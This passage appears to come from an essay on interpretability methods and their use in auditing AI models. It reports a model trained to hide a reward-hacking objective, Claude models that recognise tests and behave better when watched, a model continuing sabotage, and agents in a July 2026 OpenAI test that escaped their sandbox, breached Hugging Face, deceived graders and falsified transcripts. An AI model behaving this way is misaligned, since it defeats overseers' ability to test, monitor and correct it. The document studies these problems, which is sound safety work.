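Interventions are supposed to be more reliable than descriptions because they test what a network uses. One influential approach, causal abstraction, starts with an algorithm that the network might be running and looks for where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers use a map φ that turns activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold a given variable. They copy those numbers from one run into another, as in activation patching, and convert the list back into activations with the inverse of φ. The test counts as a success if the network then answers as the algorithm would after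 the same swap, and the share of successes is called interchange intervention accuracy.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name. When φ was a small neural network, the accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a smaller random network with a different task, the most complex maps reached over 80%.

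The map φ has its own trained weights, so it can learn the task the network never learned. He and colleagues warned of the same problem with complex decoders.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
- different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer;
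- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, each input leaves a unique pattern, so φ can identify the input and return an activation that gives the required answer. The theorem proves only that the map exists, and researchers may not be able to find it by training. For one algorithm on the smaller task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a complex map. The theorem also doesn't cover the random Pythia models, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence for those results is experimental.

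Linear maps did not have this problem. Their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model. Most published work uses linear maps, and the experiment that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" also changed activations along fixed directions. But researchers who allow only linear maps must assume that networks store information linearly, and will miss anything stored another way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled rule for how complex a map to allow.

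### Several circuits for one behaviour

In a trained network, the problem may instead be that too many explanations meet the usual standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B that each copy it, and an output that is 1 if either neuron is 1. If a researcher silences B, the output still always equals X, so A alone looks like a complete circuit. Likewise, silencing A makes B look like a complete circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and play the same role in the network.

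Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence can't single out one value for it, however much of that evidence they collect. The explanation here is non-identifiable from the tests described so far, but a different test settles it. Setting X to 0 and forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, whereas a circuit with only B would output 0, so this rules out that circuit. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons.

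*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations for a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could stand for logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average, which gives 45,543 interpretations in total.

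Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two algorithms by swapping activations between runs, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

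These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one harmless connection added counts as a new circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have little behaviour they can use to tell explanations apart. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had only one. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so nobody knows how many rival explanations a published circuit has.

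Méloux and colleagues accept that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a behaviour may not need a unique explanation. But in the example with two neurons, people who believed in different circuits would make the same predictions for every normal input and different ones for what happens when A breaks. Safety researchers often want to know what a model will do in conditions that nobody has tested, where explanations that have matched so far may lead to different predictions.

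Non-identifiability has two main sources, which need different remedies. One is underspecification, where the data vary too little to rule out all but one explanation. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal in the recorded data. Probes that read the first, the second or their average will all be equally accurate, and their predictions will differ only on new data where the numbers differ. Underspecification mostly affects probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only simple probes.

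Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour, like neurons A and B. It mostly affects ablation and circuit searches, and it is one reason self-repair can hide the effect of a lesion. A preference for simple explanations doesn't remove it, as the two-neuron example shows. Researchers need more varied interventions to separate the mechanisms, but in a large network they don't know in advance which interventions will work.

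### Comparing a trained network with random ones

The most direct protection against false discoveries is to run the whole analysis on random networks too. These serve as a null model, a picture of what the method would find if the network had learned nothing relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher creates B randomised copies of the network, applies the same method to each and calculates

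p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099.

The researchers tried the test with 100 copies on three common probing tasks. For the third task, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them.

| What the probe predicted | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
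|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from the token vectors alone | Clearly better by the final layers |

In the last task, a probe on the token vectors explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The model had learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

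Comparing a trained model with random copies measures what the trained layers add. Most of the information about parts of speech is already in the tokens, and random layers preserve it, so a trained model can contain this information and still fail to beat the random copies.

The right null model depends on the question. Randomising all the weights shows whether training mattered at all, randomising one block shows whether that block mattered, and comparing against a partly trained copy shows whether a result appeared late in training. Several of these tests take no more compute than running the model once, so researchers who have the weights could use them on large models.

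Null models have two main weaknesses. First, a researcher can compare the wrong quantity. Anyone who had compared only the average description scores from Heap and colleagues, for example, would have missed the abstract features in trained models. Second, beating a random network shows only that training produced something, not that the model uses it or which of several circuits is the right one. Nor would a null model have ruled out the "Donkey Kong transistor", since the game does depend on it.

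### Reporting uncertainty

In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave many teams the same brain scans and the same question, and the teams reached different results. Neuroscientists learned from this that even a correct analysis can depend heavily on who does it. Interpretability researchers often publish one circuit or one accuracy figure, found with one set of prompts and one random starting point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis with resampled prompts and different settings, and publishing the range of results. Researchers can reuse saved activations for much of this, so it need not take much computation.

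This shows how much of a result comes from chance and from arbitrary choices. It can't make a non-identifiable explanation unique, because A and B will stay tied however many prompts of the same kind are added. In that case, the paper recommends publishing every explanation that fits. For the two neurons, that would mean reporting that either is enough and that nothing more can be concluded from the tests so far.

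### Five principles from neuroscience

Researchers need more than statistical tests to decide what to conclude from a real effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this with five principles from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They first give a general warning that results depend on the method of measurement. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output.

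1. *Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.* A researcher who records single neurons tends to explain behaviour with single neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still decode what an animal's task involved after they had excluded every neuron that was selective by itself. In the chip, the useful units are registers and adders, which someone studying single transistors would miss.

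2. *Separate information that is present from information that the system uses.* People's brains carry information about what they are looking at across much of the visual system, but only some of it predicts how they categorise the object. Researchers can test this by erasing the information, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT.

3. *Separate having an effect from having a particular role.* The songbirds that recovered after losing a brain area show how misleading an effect can be. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which operation a part performs, and to predict which later quantities should change and which should not. Someone who claimed that a transistor was for *Donkey Kong* would have to predict that it does nothing in other games.

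4. *Find out how the roles depend on each other.* Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain become active. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side in 2016, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. So each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

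5. *Look for what stays the same, and reconsider the unit.* If researchers train several sparse autoencoders on one model, the individual features may differ while the larger spaces they occupy remain similar. The stable description may therefore be at a higher level than the one where the research began.

Researchers resolved the overdetermination in the mouse experiment by lesioning both sides together. Silencing one side at a time would have suggested that neither was necessary, just as silencing A or B alone does in the small network. Testing combinations is manageable with two candidates, but 1,000 components have 499,500 pairs, and backup mechanisms may involve more than two parts.

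Hu and colleagues report no new experiments, so we don't yet know whether people who follow the principles make fewer mistakes. The principles also leave open how much evidence is enough and which of the many possible operations to test. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with the chip, because they could have searched for an adder only if they had already known that processors contain adders.

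## Examining Claude models before release

Researchers can test a method on a real language model by deliberately training in a problem and checking whether the method finds it. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, then asked other people to examine the model and work out what was wrong with it. This exercise, which the company calls an auditing game, is practice for examining a new model before release, when nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

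### A planted objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team trained the Haiku model. Companies often train a language model with a second network, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The language model learns to give answers that score well. The team wrote documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Haiku learned about the study from these documents, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

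To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind all of the model's odd habits, which is to get high scores from the reward model by exploiting its known biases. Noticing one habit, such as putting chocolate in strange places, is not enough.

Several teams won this game, the exercise that Amodei found encouraging. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes relied crucially on access to the training data. When Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the game, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way of finding those documents. A developer has the training data for its own models, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the harmful data might be extremely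 rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an examination of the model's internals before release, which the company believes was the first for a frontier model. In about 52,000 behavioural trials designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, the model acted deceptively twice. It did nothing wrong in a separate set of 100 scenarios in which it could, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct. But in more than 80% of those scenarios, its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

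Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 out of 100 test scenarios, it will misbehave in 8% of the other 20, for a measured rate of 1.6%. In real use, where it seldom suspects a test, the rate will be close to 8%. Running more trials won't correct the estimate, because they all have the same bias.

Researchers could discard every trial in which the model mentions a test. In this example, the remaining 20 trials would give the correct 8%, but only if the model mentions a test whenever it recognises one. If it also recognised the test in 10 of those 20 trials without mentioning it, the estimate would be 4%, and nobody could tell from the transcripts that this was too low.

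Because of this problem, Anthropic did not report full results for one set of scenarios for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that the model had often recognised the scenarios and that Anthropic no longer trusted them to show how the model would behave in similar real situations.

### Steering away from the recognition

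To find out whether the model's unspoken recognition of tests mattered, Anthropic first trained a sparse autoencoder on Sonnet 4.5's middle layer and compared a version from early in post-training with the finished model. Features for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were among those whose activity on the misalignment tests had grown most. In the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured these features only while the model read the prompt, so its later remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic therefore thinks the model had the ability early on, and that training made the recognition more prominent.

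The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
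|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 5% for most directions, 8 to 9% at most |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random features from the same autoencoder, using vectors as long as those for the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions. The control is stricter than using random directions, but it matches only the ten feature directions in length, because the four prompt contrasts had different lengths. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled output, and the 8 to 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates a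 typical direction's effect.

In one scenario, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students and can delete the incriminating files during maintenance, when nobody will log the deletion. Normally Sonnet 4.5 refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model did not reason in writing about the deletion, whereas unsteered models usually do when they misbehave in such scenarios. Anthropic accepts that the steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

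Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. It also thinks much of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 is genuine, because the older model misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any steering. The company found no evidence of a strategy to fool the evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test just reminds the model of its ethical principles. When the model misbehaved under steering, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stresses that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model.

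Anthropic's reading depends on what the 14 directions represent. If recognition of a test is the direction (1, 0) and concern for ethics is (0, 1), steering away from (0.7, 0.7) weakens both, and the model may misbehave only because its concern for ethics is weaker. Peiris raised a similar objection to the emotion vectors. Anthropic thinks the 14 directions are unlikely to mix the two because the contrasting prompts say nothing about good or bad behaviour, though it can't rule this out. The 100 scenarios also closely resembled ones from the model's training, where it could have learned to connect such situations with good behaviour.

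One way to settle this is for researchers to use models whose reaction to tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when someone is evaluating them, so that researchers can check whether steering brings back the behaviour they trained in.

### Turning an activation into a description

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment worked because the researchers already suspected what to look for. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for cases where researchers have only a vague idea of what to look for. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text.

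Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and save one activation h, usually from about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
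4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is discrete text, so it has to learn by reinforcement. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. In an invented example, if "a text about geography" leads to an error of 0.3 and "a question about the capital of Texas" to 0.1, the verbaliser will learn to write more descriptions like the second.

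The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L/V,

where L is the average squared error and V is the error from always guessing the average activation. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text as their scores rose. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model reading the text would be thinking about. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its original way of writing. The descriptions stay readable, but they inherit unknown biases from Opus 4.5's guesses.

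The two copies might still develop a private code inside normal-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

A verbaliser can also score well largely by copying the text the model has just read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a paper from November 2026, describes a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations instead of one. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The paper also reports that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the whole system. The copying did not hurt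 the new version's results on the researchers' other tests.

### Findings on Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight hints that the user's first language was Russian, long before it began to answer. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. This is good evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check in the training data.

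In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they referred to deception only when it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the first part of this conclusion, showing that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

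Editing a description can also steer the model. The researchers repeated the Claude 3.5 Haiku rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6 and found a plan for "rabbit" at the newline. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the results. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but only about half of the attempts worked as intended. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on the rhyme, although it had worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The plan may matter most at a different layer of Opus 4.6 or be spread over several tokens.

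The researchers next looked for unspoken suspicion of tests. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Anthropic reports the results:

- 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced suspicion
- 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems
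- under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai

The measure counts a response if any of 50 descriptions is flagged, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description would be enough to mark about 5% of responses. The low figure for real conversations shows that false alarms are rare there, but they could be more common on text that looks like a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. Rewriting 11 sets of test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from recognising a test moved the measure in the expected direction.

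So the measure tracks something related to suspicion, but its percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often the model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it. Recognising a programming benchmark is also less worrying than suspecting a safety test, since a model has little reason to solve a programming problem differently just because it comes from a benchmark.

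The more capable Claude Mythos Preview gave similar results. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, summarises Anthropic's finding that the model's activations showed an unspoken recognition of the test in about 29% of sessions.

### The auditing game with NLAs

Anthropic then returned to the Haiku model with the planted objective. The auditor was now an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder were trained only on general text. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Successful agents typically got the model to show an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions that connected the habit to known biases of reward models.

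The gain is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed in about six out of seven attempts, and some features of the set-up favoured the NLA. The researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA at the usual depth produced text about some of the individual biases but never about reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. This would also be true in a real audit, but it means the NLA drew on what the model had learned as well as on the activation it was given.

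The researchers also changed the grading rules because they thought the earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, but an NLA supplies this kind of evidence, so the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

NLAs mainly helped the agents connect the odd habits they had found to a common cause, and did not help them find significantly more habits. When the agents could search just the first stage of the training data, where the invented documents were, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

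### When a fluent description is false

The descriptions often contain false statements. In one, the model had supposedly read the words "Wearing my white jacket" when it was actually reading the couplet about a carrot. Another, for a passage on Korean history, included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Anyone can catch such errors by checking the original text, but nobody can check in the same way whether the model was "thinking" about deception.

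Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the errors they could check. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements of details such as names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual statements. The error rate stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm what they find with other methods.

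These rules may not work as well for statements about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a capable language model trained on a lot of text about AI safety. Given an activation that represents a blackmail scenario, it might add that the model suspects a test because that would make a plausible story, and it could repeat this mistake at every token. A linear probe can also give misleading results, but it does much less computation on the activation, so it is less able to add false details.

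NLAs also take a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens, so researchers read only selected parts of long transcripts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of the same model with little loss, so researchers can train new NLAs less often.

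### Mythos 5.2 and unwritten reasoning

When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it expected the model's written reasoning to be reasonably faithful, though it had no good test of this. Later evidence was less reassuring. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, researchers had Mythos Preview take over tasks in which someone had already begun to compromise research. A late version of the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When it did, its actions were much more likely to differ from its written reasoning.

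Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026. It solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, as Lindsey reported the following month. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but the model's ability to reason without writing it out makes that harder to confirm by reading its output.

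A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than those layers can carry out, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. The written reasoning is then part of the computation, so anyone monitoring it can see at least some of what the model relies on. As a model learns to do more within its layers, it can solve harder problems without written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra can reason outside the usual written sequence, so it may solve even more without written reasoning.

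This makes it more valuable to read a model's activations, and Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. A reasoning step that the model does not write down must still exist in those activations, as "Texas" did when Haiku reasoned from Dallas to Austin. Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that reading activations does not require a model's cooperation the way reading its transcript does, but adds that his probes detect which concepts are present, not what the model intends.

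Unwritten reasoning is also harder to read. Several steps may take place in different layers at a single token, and each of Anthropic's NLAs reads only one layer, so it could report one step and miss another, or miss them all. Attribution graphs can follow steps from layer to layer, but they become less reliable over long chains. Researchers also can't check their description of an internal step against a written account of the same step.

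Outside examiners have less access to the models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model was released. It used Anthropic's API and had some information from the company, so it could study what the model wrote but not its activations.

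## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and access to the model

METR could at least question Mythos 5.2, but when it investigated an incident at OpenAI earlier in 2026, it could not use the main model involved at all. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test left their intended environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

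### The evidence METR received

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

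Many agents had tasks with no valid solution, and the reasoning in their transcripts showed them looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the automated graders. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

But the transcripts were an imperfect record, for several reasons:

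- Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board.
- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better ones that it had missed.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

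OpenAI also limited the investigation's questions, so it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question is hard to answer from transcripts alone, because the natural test is to change the circumstances and run the model again.

METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 of them and could redact other confidential information. METR says it has marked any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but acknowledges that its researchers were aware while drafting that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions.

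### A model that nobody could query

OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. By OpenAI's account, staff found evidence on 20 July linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach, had locked down the model's weights by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation four days later.

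Neither published report describes anyone examining the model's activations. Henry searched both for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. OpenAI describes reviewing written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of runs. Its staff may have done other work they did not publish. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability company, while staff were trying to understand the breaches.

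The argument for studying models while they remain controllable assumes that the models don't spoil the evidence and that researchers keep access to them. In this case, the agents spoiled a little of the evidence, and OpenAI cut off researchers' access completely. The lockdown made sense as an emergency measure, but it meant that nobody could study the model while it was most firmly controlled.

OpenAI had been able to stop the agents throughout, but did not recognize early enough that it should. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating without permission, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The people in charge of a controllable model can therefore still fail to control it.

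Anthropic has had similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder. Although it did not involve a security breach, Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4.6 and the rigged calculator shows the kind of internal evidence that could help. The transcript left unclear whether the model meant to deceive anyone, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it did not. METR had to judge the intentions of hundreds of agents from what they wrote.

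### What a later study would need

OpenAI kept the weights, so it could still examine what the model computed in July, even if nobody saved the activations at the time. The same weights and the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers could feed a saved transcript through the model and record its activations without letting it write anything or use tools, which would be much safer than running it as an agent again.

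Saving the text also takes far less storage than saving the activations. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. Every token then produces 2 megabytes of activations. If 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens each, at four bytes of text per token, the text would fill about 16 gigabytes and the activations nearly 8 petabytes, or 500,000 times as much.

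The saved text has to contain all of the model's input, including its instructions and tool results, because a missing passage can change all the activations after it. A false statement in the input does less harm to this kind of study, because the replay should include whatever the model received in July, whether or not it was true. Researchers also need the exact version of the model that ran, since companies save many versions during training.

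Computing power need not be an obstacle inside OpenAI. On METR's last visit, OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through the 3.9 billion tokens in the example would take about ten minutes, though recording activations would slow it down. A natural language autoencoder that wrote 500 tokens about every activation would produce almost two trillion tokens. That would take more than three days at the same rate, so researchers would have to choose which passages to examine closely.

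They would also need methods that work on such long records. Henry points out that Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents in complex environments. A replay would supply the activations but might not explain why an agent joined the attack.

The last requirement is permission. OpenAI says it will decide case by case whether to bring models back into use, under restrictions and monitoring, which could allow a supervised study. Existing promises to preserve models may not help. Anthropic has promised to preserve models that it releases or uses significantly inside the company, but a similar promise from OpenAI might not have covered this model, which only a small number of its staff used for research.

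### Who can look inside which models

A developer's staff can usually study its models most closely, because they have the weights, the training data and the versions saved during training. Outside researchers need the developer to give them access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of those two organisations' agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others.

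| Organisation | What it will study | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Findings mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
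| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

Goodfire's project, the one devoted to interpretability, gives an outside company white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights or activations as well as its outputs. But Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and Goodfire has other ties to the industry. Anthropic is an investor, and OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly declined. These ties are a reason to have someone else check Goodfire's findings, though they don't make the findings wrong.

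Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can use employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo Research can establish them independently.

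The July incident supports the case for giving outsiders early access to models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's own findings support this. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training continued. A pre-release examination would also not have covered the main model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

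Government institutes also test models by arrangement with developers, but these tests do not always involve looking inside the models. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions to test how well it recognises tests, a method that requires only the model's answers.

Academics mostly depend on models with published weights, and some of these are too large to study in practice. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At the same precision it would need 5.6 terabytes, or 70 such processors, just for the weights. A university group may be unable to afford that much hardware.

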